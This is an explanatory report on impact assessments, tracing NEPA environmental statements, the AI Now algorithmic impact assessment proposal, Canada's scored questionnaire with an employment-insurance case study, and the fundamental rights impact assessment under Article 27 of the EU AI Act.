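# Algorithmic impact assessments and the systemic-risk assessment of frontier AI models

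## What is an impact assessment, and why was it applied to algorithms?

An impact assessment is a structured study of a project's likely effects on people or the environment, which an agency or company completes before deciding whether to go ahead. The United States has required its federal agencies to complete environmental impact assessments since 1970, for projects like highways, dams and railways. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, proposed algorithmic impact assessments for automated decision systems, meaning software that makes, or helps an official make, a decision about a person or group. More recently, the companies behind the most capable AI models have begun to test them for severe dangers, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and EU law now requires this kind of assessment. Algorithmic impact assessments and these assessments of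 AI models share a good deal of vocabulary but examine different things.

### The environmental impact statement

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. It required a "detailed statement" of environmental effects, which officials came to call an environmental impact statement, for every major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. Approving a project can count as a federal action, so the requirement also covers projects that other people want to build. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, no agency had the power to enforce the law, and at first no regulations explained how to comply.

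Most proposals never get a full environmental impact statement, which an agency writes when it foresees significant effects. If it expects none, or cannot tell, it generally writes a shorter environmental assessment, and some categories of action need neither document, as the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains. This early sorting determines which projects are examined closely.

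The text of the law as it stood in March 2026, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, lists five things that a full statement must cover:

- the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the action;
- the foreseeable harmful effects that the agency could not avoid if it went ahead;
- a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, with an analysis of any harm that would come from doing nothing;
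- the relation between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- any federal resources that the project would commit irreversibly.

Other agencies and the public can comment at set points. The agency in charge must first obtain comments from any other federal agency that has legal authority over the effects or special expertise in them. The comments of federal, state and local environmental agencies then go with the statement to the President and the public. The U.S. Code also requires the agency to ask for public comment on alternatives when it announces that it is starting work on the statement. For one current U.S. Navy project, the public could comment from 24 June to 24 July 2026, and the Navy expects to finish the statement and record its decision in late summer 2027. For another, the Navy published a draft statement and took comments on it for sixty days,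 according to its *Public Comments* page.

The agency may still choose the damaging option after all this, because NEPA prescribes only a procedure. The US Supreme Court emphasized this in 2025 in a case about an 88-mile railway meant to carry crude oil out of Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had approved the line after writing a statement that the National Law Review put at 3,600 pages. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, arguing that the Board had neglected the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other, in Gulf Coast communities that already lived with heavy pollution. A lower court largely agreed with them, but the Supreme Court did not. It described NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared*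 (2025) explains that the majority held that an agency may set a manageable limit on its review and leave out the effects of other projects separate in time or place.

People have long argued about whether requiring agencies to write assessments changes what they do. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program says the process has improved many decisions by providing information about a project's design and its alternatives. Sceptics answer that a long report can also help a bad project proceed by making it look carefully studied.

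Since 2025, the NEPA procedure has become less extensive than the one people borrowed from in 2018. For decades the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued rules on how all agencies should apply NEPA. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* made the withdrawal of those rules final on 8 January 2026. Several agencies had already rewritten their own procedures in the summer of 2025, generally making draft statements optional and cutting back public comment, according to the Harvard programme. Congress then took up a wider permitting bill, which Jones (2026), in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, described in November as affecting NEPA reviews. Critics warned that the bill's shorter timelines and narrower access to the courts could weaken scrutiny. President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *President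 Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

### Privacy, data protection and human rights

By then, impact assessments had already spread beyond environmental policy. In the United States, the E-Government Act of 2002 required federal agencies to assess the effects on privacy before buying or building computer systems that handle personal information. In the EU, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment wherever processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation must describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out its safeguards. If the risk would remain high despite these safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts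 processing the data.

Human rights assessment has a weaker legal basis. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* of 2011 ask companies to find out how their activities affect people's rights and to act on what they learn, but the principles are not legally binding. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) note in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that Facebook and Google have both commissioned human rights impact assessments of their own products.

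The same researchers compared assessment in five fields (these three, the environment and public finance) and found ten recurring components. Some are practical, such as an event that triggers the study, a time frame, a method and people to carry it out. They treat the actor and the forum as central. The actor must give an account of a project, and the forum can judge that account and demand changes. There is no forum when a company assesses its own product and keeps the result to itself.

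Watkins and colleagues also distinguish impacts from harms. A harm is something a person experiences, while an impact is a measurable proxy for it that an institution can report. For example, a forecast of railway noise in decibels is a proxy for lost sleep. The proxy can reflect the experience poorly or miss it altogether. In Corpus Christi, Texas, the environmental assessment for a highway failed to anticipate that the road would further cut off a historically Black neighbourhood shaped by segregation. The residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) cite the case in the AI Now proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, as a warning to anyone who copies this kind of assessment.

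### Software in public offices by 2018

By the time of that proposal, American public bodies were using automated decision systems in ways that could change people's lives. Police departments bought software to predict where crime would occur. School districts scored teachers with a statistical tool called the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, and in Houston the scores led to a lawsuit. Other systems matched children to schools.

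Criminal risk scores drew the most attention. Software calculates these scores from a defendant's record and other personal details to estimate how likely the person is to reoffend, and judges in many places saw them when setting bail or sentencing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined one such tool, COMPAS, in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it had marked Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The vendor replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups. Which standard courts should use is a policy question, but the answer was built into a commercial product.

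Critics called such systems black boxes, a phrase Reisman and colleagues used for opaque software that operates outside meaningful scrutiny. The systems were opaque partly because vendors claimed that the workings were trade secrets, and partly because few agencies had any explicit duty to disclose what they used. Some agencies hardly knew what they were using. When a media law class at the University of Maryland sent public records requests about risk scores to all fifty states, the students sometimes had to explain to records officials what a criminal justice algorithm was.

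Police in New Orleans used Palantir's data analysis platform for predictive policing under an agreement dated February 2012, but the system stayed hidden until the journalist Ali Winston revealed the arrangement in The Verge in February 2018. Because Palantir supplied the platform for free, it did not pass through the city's ordinary contracting process and was much less visible to the city council. Within weeks of the article, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Reisman and colleagues argued that an assessment before deployment would have brought stricter review and possibly an outright refusal, which is a reasonable guess. The case does show that a review tied to purchasing will miss systems that agencies acquire in other ways. Reisman and colleagues gave further examples, such as a Seattle police drone obtained through a federal grant, and wanted every automated decision system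 assessed before use, however the agency had acquired it.

One alternative proposed at the time was a right to an explanation, under which a person could ask why a system had decided against them. But explaining individual decisions can fail to reveal a pattern across many of them. Reisman and colleagues gave the example of the New York police practice of stopping and searching people. More than 80 per cent of those stopped were Black or Latino men, which an explanation of any single stop would not have revealed. An impact assessment looks at the whole group, and does so while it is still easy to reject the system. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst had already proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing in 2017, on similar reasoning. Another advantage, according to Watkins and colleagues, is that legislators need not work out in advance exactly what each system may do.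 They acknowledged, however, that in 2021 there was little empirical evidence that the idea would work for algorithms.

### Assessing a use and assessing a model

Each system in these examples was built for a specific task. A risk score, for instance, estimates for a court how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its assessors know which people it affects and how the court made decisions before using it, and they can compare its predictions with what defendants later did. But Reisman and colleagues insisted that an assessment of a risk score must look beyond the software to how judges and police officers shape its inputs and interpret its outputs, since bias can enter there as easily as in the code.

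A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies build it into many products. Its developer trains it on vast amounts of text, and often images, and then tunes it to follow instructions. The same model may help a student with an essay, write software for a bank and summarise a claimant's file for a welfare office. At release, the developer cannot list everyone the model will affect, because nobody has yet thought of most of its uses. The most advanced general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

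The assessor of a frontier model mostly asks what it is able to do, such as whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a power station. Testers can check for these abilities in a laboratory, but estimating the harm also requires assumptions about who would get hold of the model, what other tools they would have, and what defences they would face. Much of the concern is about events that have never happened, so the assessor can't count past cases, as they can with a risk score's errors about real defendants.

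The Utah railway case involved a similar difficulty. The Supreme Court allowed the Board to assess only the railway and leave the drilling and refining to others. If the developer of a general-purpose model likewise assessed only the model itself, it would have very little to study, since nearly all of a model's benefits and harms come from what other people build with it or ask of it.

Neither kind of assessment can replace the other. A laboratory test of a model's knowledge of biology cannot show whether a particular welfare office will wrongly cut off a disabled claimant's benefits. That depends on the office's records, its instructions to the software and how willing its staff are to overrule the software. The welfare office has neither the means nor any reason to find out whether the same model could help someone make a weapon. The EU's AI Act divides the work roughly this way. It requires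 one assessment from the provider, which develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a different one from the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority.

### Five instruments, 2018 to 2025

The procedures compared here appeared over seven years:

- **April 2018.** The AI Now Institute publishes its proposal for algorithmic impact assessments by public agencies.
- **2019.** The Canadian government makes a questionnaire of the same name compulsory for federal departments that automate decisions.
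- **From 2023.** AI developers, with Anthropic and OpenAI among the first, publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do at each level of risk.
- **2024.** The EU adopts the AI Act, with a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain deployers of high-risk systems and a systemic-risk assessment for providers of the most capable general-purpose models.
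- **July 2025.** The EU's Code of Practice gives those providers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

The dates in this list, which runs from a proposal for public agencies to the supervision of frontier models, cannot by themselves show whether the first instrument led to the last. The later instruments may have taken their form from elsewhere, such as the safety engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants, and arrived at similar wording independently.

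## How did the first algorithmic impact assessments work?

The first two designs had little in common beyond the name. The AI Now Institute's proposal of April 2018 would have required a public agency to explain an automated decision system and answer objections to it before committing to use it. The Canadian government's version, in force since 2019, is a questionnaire that officials fill in about their own software. Their answers produce a score that determines which safeguards the system needs.

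### The AI Now procedure

An agency would begin by publishing its own definition of an automated decision system. Reisman and colleagues left the wording to each agency because the right boundary depends on what the agency does. A definition that is too broad would have officials assessing their spell-checkers, while one that is too narrow could leave out the software that assigns children to schools. An education department might define such a system as any tool or statistical model that measures an individual teacher's performance. The GDPR's definition of profiling offered a starting point, but it covers only the evaluation of individuals. Some predictive policing software forecasts crime by location rather than by person, yet it affects everyone who lives where police are sent.

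Agencies that define which systems are covered can use the definition to exempt themselves. Reisman and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring every agency to publish its definition at least once, even if it believed it had no covered systems, so that outsiders could judge whether the definition was reasonable.

The agency would then list every system it already used or planned to use, with its purpose, its reach, the rules for staff who use it and a timetable for introducing it. Reisman and colleagues thought this list would be valuable even without the later steps, and pointed to Seattle, where a city law required departments to disclose their surveillance technology. By March 2018 the departments had not started the full reports required for equipment already in use, but the city had begun to publish a plain list of that equipment, so residents could ask about specific items.

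The agency would then assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and say what it would do about each problem it found. Ideally it would set the list of possible harms in advance, so that people could compare assessments. It would also have to talk to the affected communities before the formal comment period opened, and explain why the system would leave them better off on balance. It would provide a version detailed enough for specialists to check and a plain-language summary for everyone else.

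The last document was a plan for letting outside researchers examine the system once it was running, for example within six months. Few residents have the time or skill to test software themselves. For many systems, the researchers could work without the source code, using the inputs, the outputs and basic facts about the algorithm, though they would often need the training data or a record of past decisions. The agency would keep a public log of which researchers it admitted and why. Affected communities could nominate researchers they trusted and help choose the questions, and the researchers would publish their findings.

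The agency had to publish all four documents before making its final decision to use the system, and the public could comment on them separately or together. If the agency still refused to fix a problem after the comments, people could go to an oversight body or to court. They might argue that the agency had failed to disclose a system, accepted a vendor's sweeping claim of trade secrecy, or missed a serious harm in its assessment. A successful challenge could stop the agency from using a system that failed to benefit the affected communities.

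That power goes further than the requirement to prepare an environmental impact statement, which leaves an agency free to choose a harmful option once it has studied the harm. It is also the least developed part of the proposal. Reisman and colleagues did not say how a court should decide whether a system benefits a community, or what should happen when it benefits one community and harms another. For example, a faster system for processing benefits claims might help most claimants but reject more of those whose records are incomplete.

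Finally, the agency would repeat the assessment on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years, with new periods for comment and challenge. A light update would be enough if neither the system nor its setting had changed much. Apart from this exception, every system that met the agency's definition would go through the same steps, whether it scheduled school buses or scored defendants.

### Trade secrets, box-ticking and unpaid auditors

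Reisman and colleagues expected vendors to resist by claiming trade secrecy. They accepted that some information about a system has real commercial value, but not that this applied to the system's existence, the agency's reason for buying it or the results of the agency's own assessment. The agency has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when it can require the vendor to give up any claim to secrecy over how the system was tested and whether it affects groups unequally. If the vendor refuses, the agency can buy from someone else. Reisman and colleagues hoped that vendors would start to compete on openness.

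This leverage depends on the agency having another vendor and being willing to reject the deal. It is weakest when the agency pays nothing, as in New Orleans, where the police had little reason to bargain with Palantir over a gift.

A second worry was that agencies would complete the assessment as a formality and then forget about it, as critics say employers do with sexual harassment training. The right of challenge was meant to prevent this, since an agency would take more care over a document it might have to defend in court. But the people most affected by welfare or policing software are often the least able to pay a lawyer to bring a challenge.

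Reisman and colleagues feared that outside auditing would become "an unfunded tax on researchers" and on the communities they worked with, who would be doing the government's testing for free. Auditors on the agency's own staff would be paid, but might come to share its interests. Reisman and colleagues suggested an independent office serving the whole government, modeled on an inspector general, or a fund to pay external auditors. They did not estimate what either would cost.

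### New York City

New York City seemed the most likely place to try the procedure. Reisman and colleagues used the city's purchasing process as their example. That process begins when an agency identifies a need and ends when the comptroller registers the contract, and the assessment would take place before the contract was signed. The city council had already voted in December 2017 to create a task force on automated decision systems. Meredith Whittaker, who co-wrote the AI Now proposal, joined it in 2018.

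The task force never assessed a system. In 2019 some members complained publicly that the city would not tell them which systems its agencies used, so they could not complete the disclosure step, which AI Now had placed near the beginning of its procedure. The final report, in November 2019, made general recommendations, including a central office to guide agencies, and the mayor created the post of algorithms management and policy officer. A 2022 city law required agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. This resembles AI Now's disclosure step, but New York did not adopt the rest of the procedure, which included a comment period, access for researchers and a right of challenge.

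### How Canada came to use a questionnaire

In Canada, the work began inside the government. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that sets rules for how federal departments are run. Its staff, the Treasury Board Secretariat, started drafting a directive on automated decisions in October 2017, six months before AI Now published its proposal. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, more than 100 people from across the public service attended a workshop on the directive in January 2018. The government launched the directive on 4 March 2019 and required new systems to comply from 1 April 2020.

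AI Now may still have influenced the result. The draft history in the Government of Canada's *Directive sur les processus décisionnels automatisés* shows that "automated decision system" became the directive's basic term on 6 June 2018, two months after the AI Now proposal had used the phrase throughout. On the same day, the drafters added requirements that varied with a system's level of impact. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a paper from later in 2018 by Corriveau, a government lawyer working at the Secretariat, has aims that closely resemble AI Now's. Both sets of aims include increasing officials' capacity to evaluate these systems and to foresee unfair procedures, and opening the systems to external review. However, Corriveau does not cite the AI Now proposal, and the two groups could have drawn on the same academic debate.

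Corriveau described an electronic survey instead of the long written reports that earlier kinds of impact assessment required. If every department answered the same questions, researchers could compare systems across the government. The scores would be visible, so officials could see which answers added risk and change the design. The government also had a problem with public trust. Corriveau quoted a 2018 poll in which only 30 per cent of Canadians found it acceptable to use algorithms to decide who gets government support such as employment insurance.

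Turning answers into a score was harder than writing the questions. Corriveau called it "our greatest challenge" and said the team had built two scoring systems but was satisfied with neither. The team planned to run many real cases through the questionnaire and see whether the results looked right.

### Which systems need an assessment

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is exempt because of the law that created it. The directive also excludes the armed forces and national security systems, although the guide urges departments to apply as much of it to security systems as they safely can.

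For the departments it covers, the directive applies whenever software makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. If a program summarises an applicant's file for an officer, or picks out the strongest CVs for interview, the department must assess it, even though a person makes the final decision. This scope is wider than the phrase "automated decision" might suggest, and it prevents a department from avoiding the directive by having an official click "approve".

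A department does not have to assess a program that only applies a fixed legal rule, such as one that turns away anyone under 18 where the regulations set that age limit. Spam filters and experiments that affect no real clients are also exempt. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless the department has significantly changed them since.

### How the questionnaire produces a score

The questionnaire has two parts. The risk questions cover the project, the software, the decision and the people it affects, and a higher total means a riskier system. The mitigation questions ask what the department has done to control those risks. As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* divided the points as follows:

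| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total for risk | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| Total for mitigation | 41 | 77 |

Some of the risk questions are factual, such as whether the algorithm is a trade secret or whether the system takes in personal information. Others require judgement. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the wording prepared in the spring of 2025. In that version, officials rate the impact on people's rights, their dignity and privacy, their health, their economic interests and the environment, each on a four-point scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". They also say how long the effects of a decision could last and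 whether they could be reversed.

The tool adds up the risk points and reduces the total by 15 per cent if the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum. It then expresses the result as a percentage of the 169 available risk points. A result of up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 per cent is Level II, 51 to 75 per cent is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV (very high impact).

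Suppose a department's answers come to 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53 per cent, which puts the system at Level III. To earn the deduction, the department needs 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points, which rounds up to 62. With 62, its risk score falls from 90 to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system moves down to Level II, whereas with 61 it stays at Level III.

A department with 61 points' worth of safeguards would therefore get the same score as one with none, but one more point can change the level. The deduction changes the level only for systems that start slightly above a boundary. A system with a risk score of 65 per cent would fall to 55 per cent and remain at Level III however good its safeguards were.

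The deduction gives departments a reason to add safeguards early, and a system that officials monitor closely probably does need less outside control. But the Secretariat calls the result an *impact* level, and a good audit trail does not reduce the harm a wrong decision does to the person who receives it. A department can also get the deduction without consulting anyone. The four consultation questions carry 10 of the 77 points, so a department that scores zero on all of them could still reach 67, or 87 per cent.

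On the risk side, the data questions carry 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact. A system that scored the maximum for impact and for the type of decision, and zero everywhere else, would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, and would be placed at Level II. No real system would score so unevenly, and some of the data questions concern serious dangers, such as training data that under-represents some of the people the system will judge. Still, a harmful system built on simple, well-kept data can look safer than it is. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, warned that people can misread the scores from tools like Canada's and so add to the risk, especially when there is little guidance on using them.

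Officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate the risk on risk questions, where the lowest score means the least risk. In the example above, if not knowing the answers took just six points off the department's 90, its score would fall to 84, just under 50 per cent, and its system would drop to Level II without any extra safeguards. The 2025 wording partly addresses this by letting officials answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data is biased or unrepresentative, and requiring them to explain why.

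A department fills in the questionnaire when design begins and again shortly before the system goes into use. Several questions change from whether officials will test the system on different groups to whether they have done so. The second set of answers takes precedence over the first, and the department must publish it in English and French on the government's open data website before the system starts operating. After that, it must review the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

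### What each level requires

The safeguards for each level appear in an appendix to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In the text of April 2023, the main ones were:

| Level | Review by outside experts | Human involvement | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
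| III | At least one expert | A person must make the final decision | The official in charge of the department |
| IV | At least two experts | A person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board |

The boundary between Levels II and III matters most to the people affected by the decisions, because at Level III and above a human must make the final decision. In the worked example, the 62nd mitigation point would remove both that requirement and the need for the head of the department to approve the system.

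Other duties also increase with the level. Under the 2023 text, a department at Level I had to publish a general explanation of how the system worked, but did not have to tell people that software was involved in their case. At higher levels it had to give notice, and anyone refused a benefit was entitled to an explanation of that decision. At every level, departments had to tell people how to contest a decision.

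The government then proposed tighter rules for the lower levels. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from that November, would have required notice at every level and, at Levels I and II, approval by an assistant deputy minister, one of a department's most senior officials. It would also have let staff override the software even where the software could decide alone. The draft kept the rule that a person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV. When the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, it said the changes made senior officials more accountable and the systems more transparent.

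On trade secrets, the directive adopts part of what AI Now wanted. A department that licenses commercial software must ensure that the government can obtain and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and can bring in outsiders to do the testing. But the government chooses these outsiders, and a university researcher who suspects that a system is biased has no right under the directive to examine it. AI Now would have required every agency to plan for requests from such researchers.

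Neither the 2023 text of the directive nor the 2024 draft includes a public comment period or a way to challenge the assessment itself. A person can contest the decision in their own case, but the directive provides no oversight body where they can argue that a department scored its system too low. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can impose any consequence that federal financial law allows.

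Expert review is the main outside check. The reviewer might be a university researcher, a contractor, someone from an advocacy group or an official from another part of government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) asks for at least five years' relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and work, and suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers start by comparing the questionnaire's answers with the evidence. If an answer looks wrong, they should stop until the department has dealt with it, because a wrong answer could put the system at the wrong impact level and lead to the wrong safeguards.

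However, the department chooses the reviewer and often pays the fee, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. The department can also publish a summary instead of the full review, although it must consult the reviewer when writing it. The larger gap is at Level I, where there is no expert review, so a department that underestimates its risks enough to land there avoids the people most likely to notice the mistake.

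### One published assessment: employment insurance

A published assessment of a system for handling employment insurance, which Canada pays to people who have lost their jobs, shows how the questionnaire works in practice. When new information about a claim arrives, such as a corrected employment record, an officer has to recalculate the benefit. This has produced about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department in charge trained a model to predict whether recalculating a claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the claims where the model predicts no change and send the others to officers.

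Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the system 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, and places it at Level I. The questionnaire was shorter then. If the maximum risk score was 126, as in 2024, the system scored 24 per cent, one or two points below the start of Level II. Its 29 mitigation points, out of a probable maximum of 46, were too few to qualify for the deduction, so its final score was also 30.

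Questions about data accounted for 18 of the 30 points. The system received four points each for using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other computer systems. Questions about impact added only nine points. Officials judged that the decision would have little or no impact on claimants' rights, health or economic interests, that any effects would be brief and reversible, and that claimants were not particularly vulnerable. The last judgment is questionable because claimants have recently lost their income.

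The officials did identify the worst outcome, in which the model marks a claim as unchanged when the person was owed more money. They put the model's accuracy at identifying claims with no change in benefits at 90 per cent. This could mean that the model recognises 90 per cent of the claims that need no change, or that 90 per cent of the claims it marks for closing need none. Only the second figure would measure how often the department closes a file by mistake. If that is what the officials meant, about 10,000 of every 100,000 closed files would be closed wrongly, leaving some people underpaid and others overpaid.

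The department had some protection against these errors. Staff would check a random sample of the claims that the model marked as unchanged, and an officer would recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about the file. But Level I did not require the department to tell claimants that a model was sorting their files, so a claimant who was owed money and heard nothing would have had little reason to ask.

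The department gave the same two sentences, about reducing the backlog and letting officers concentrate on important cases, as its written answer to six separate questions. In two of those answers it was supposed to explain why the impact would be small, first on people's rights and then on their dignity and privacy, but it mentioned none of these. The department also contradicted itself. It said in the risk questions that the system connects to other IT systems, but in the mitigation questions it claimed a point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other. An expert reviewer would probably have caught this, but the department didn't have to appoint one at Level I.

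The assessment shows other omissions. The department consulted no one outside the federal government, did not analyse how the data might affect women and men or other groups differently, and said that the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations. It had a documented process for testing the data for bias, but had not published it. The Canadian tool's main achievement for outsiders is that they can read each answer and see how many points it received. The Canadian government has since used the published assessments as one source for a public register of its AI systems.

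### How the tool has grown

The questionnaire was short at first, and a note in an early version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, put the time needed to complete it at 35 minutes. In May 2024 it had 51 risk questions worth up to 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth up to 46, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page on the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* at the time. Two years later it had 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, and the maximum mitigation score had risen by two thirds, to 77. The rule for the deduction and the boundaries between the levels stayed the same throughout.

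Most of the new risk questions concern the technology. In 2024 there was one question about the system's capabilities, which carried no points, and two about the algorithm. By 2026 there were nine questions on each, together worth 32 points. The points for consultation also rose, from two to ten.

These changes came out of regular reviews of the directive, which the government is supposed to carry out every two years. The first amendments followed in April 2021. For the next set, the Secretariat consulted more than 30 groups in 2022, including universities, unions and the Canadian Human Rights Commission. The amendments of April 2023 widened the directive's scope and added requirements on testing for bias. They also added questions about why a department wanted to automate and how the system would affect people with disabilities. The review that ended in June 2025 added more detailed questions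 about systems, algorithms and impacts, and more room for written explanations.

Several questions in the 2025 wording would have been awkward to answer for the employment insurance system. Officials must now say whether the service reaches groups that face discrimination or exclusion, rather than whether clients are "particularly vulnerable". If it does, they must name the groups and explain how the department will protect them. They must also say whether they have looked for data that could stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postal code can for race, and estimate the harm to people the system wrongly includes or overlooks, such as a claimant whose file the model closes by mistake.

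## What does the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment require?

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to describe, before first using certain high-risk AI systems, how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. Unlike Canada's questionnaire for federal departments, it covers some private companies as well as public bodies, and it produces no score. The European Commission's first draft of the Act contained no such duty. The European Parliament added it in June 2023, according to *Zooming in on AI*, a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman. No deployer has to comply yet, because the EU has postponed the start from August 2026 to December 2027.

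### Which deployers must assess

An annex to the EU AI Act lists the high-risk uses of AI, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. *Article 27* requires two groups of deployers of these high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

The first group is public bodies and private companies that provide public services, such as a private operator of social housing. They must assess any system on the list unless it helps to run critical infrastructure, such as a water or electricity network. The second group is deployers, public or private, that use AI to judge whether individuals are creditworthy or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

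A town hall that uses AI to screen job applications must carry out an assessment, but a private manufacturer using the same product does not have to, even though a rejected applicant loses just as much. The Spanish consumer federation CECU criticised this limited scope in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025).

### The six required parts

The assessment must contain:

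- **(a)** a description of the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the purpose that the provider intended;
- **(b)** the period over which the deployer will use the system, and how often;
- **(c)** the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in that particular context;
- **(d)** the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information that the provider has supplied;
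- **(e)** how the deployer will put human oversight into practice, following the provider's instructions;
- **(f)** what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its arrangements for complaints.

Most of the analysis has to happen under point (d). Point (f) covers the response after something has gone wrong, and human oversight is the only preventive measure on the list. Unlike a US agency preparing an environmental impact statement, a deployer doesn't have to explain why it wants to use AI at all or compare the system with an alternative.

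The deployer also does not have to consult anybody. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a proposal for a participatory version of the assessment, points out that Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests involving stakeholders. But recitals help courts interpret a law and do not themselves create duties.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of its own or on one by the provider. If the deployer later considers any of the six parts out of date, it must update the information. The Act sets no schedule for reviews, so updates depend on the deployer noticing a change.

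### Who sees the result

The deployer must send the assessment's results and a completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. There is an exception for systems that an authority has urgently allowed onto the market, for example for reasons of public security.

After sending the results, the deployer does not have to wait for approval. Article 27 has no equivalent of the GDPR's duty to consult the authority first when a high risk remains, so a deployer can report a serious risk to people's rights and then start using the system. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may still prohibit what the system does.

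The public sees much less of the assessment than the authority does. Public bodies must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, but police, migration and border authorities are exempt from publishing theirs. Banks and insurers do not have to register their use. CECU reports that civil rights organisations fear a "tick box culture", partly because the Act does not give the public access to the full documents and contains little about input from experts and the people affected.

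National bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request an assessment from the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. The authority must obtain it from the deployer where necessary. An equality body could use this power to investigate complaints about a bank without relying on what the bank chose to publish.

Penalties for ignoring Article 27 will vary by country because the Act leaves them to each member state. The Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover apply to breaches of deployers' general duties, but not to breaches of Article 27.

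Many deployers will also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment for the same system. Article 27 originally stated that the fundamental rights assessment would "complement" the data protection assessment. Since July 2026, it has also allowed deployers to refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in. This saves work where the two overlap, for example in describing how a benefits system uses claimants' records. But deployers may copy their privacy analysis and give little thought to the other rights.

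### The postponement and the draft template

The start date of Article 27 for the high-risk uses in the annex has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU rules. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament and the member states agreed, and the amending regulation was signed on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. Guides written before July 2026 often still give the old date.

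Many systems already on the market will stay exempt for longer. If a provider first sold a system before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The regulation's preamble extends this to further units of the same type and model. A bank that buys an unchanged 2027 credit-scoring product in 2029 might therefore not have to assess it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has changed.

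The template is still a draft, published on 16 November 2026 by the Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for writing it. The office is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test the draft on one of their own systems. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes a set of questions that follow the six points of Article 27, accompanied by a draft notice explaining who must do an assessment and when. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

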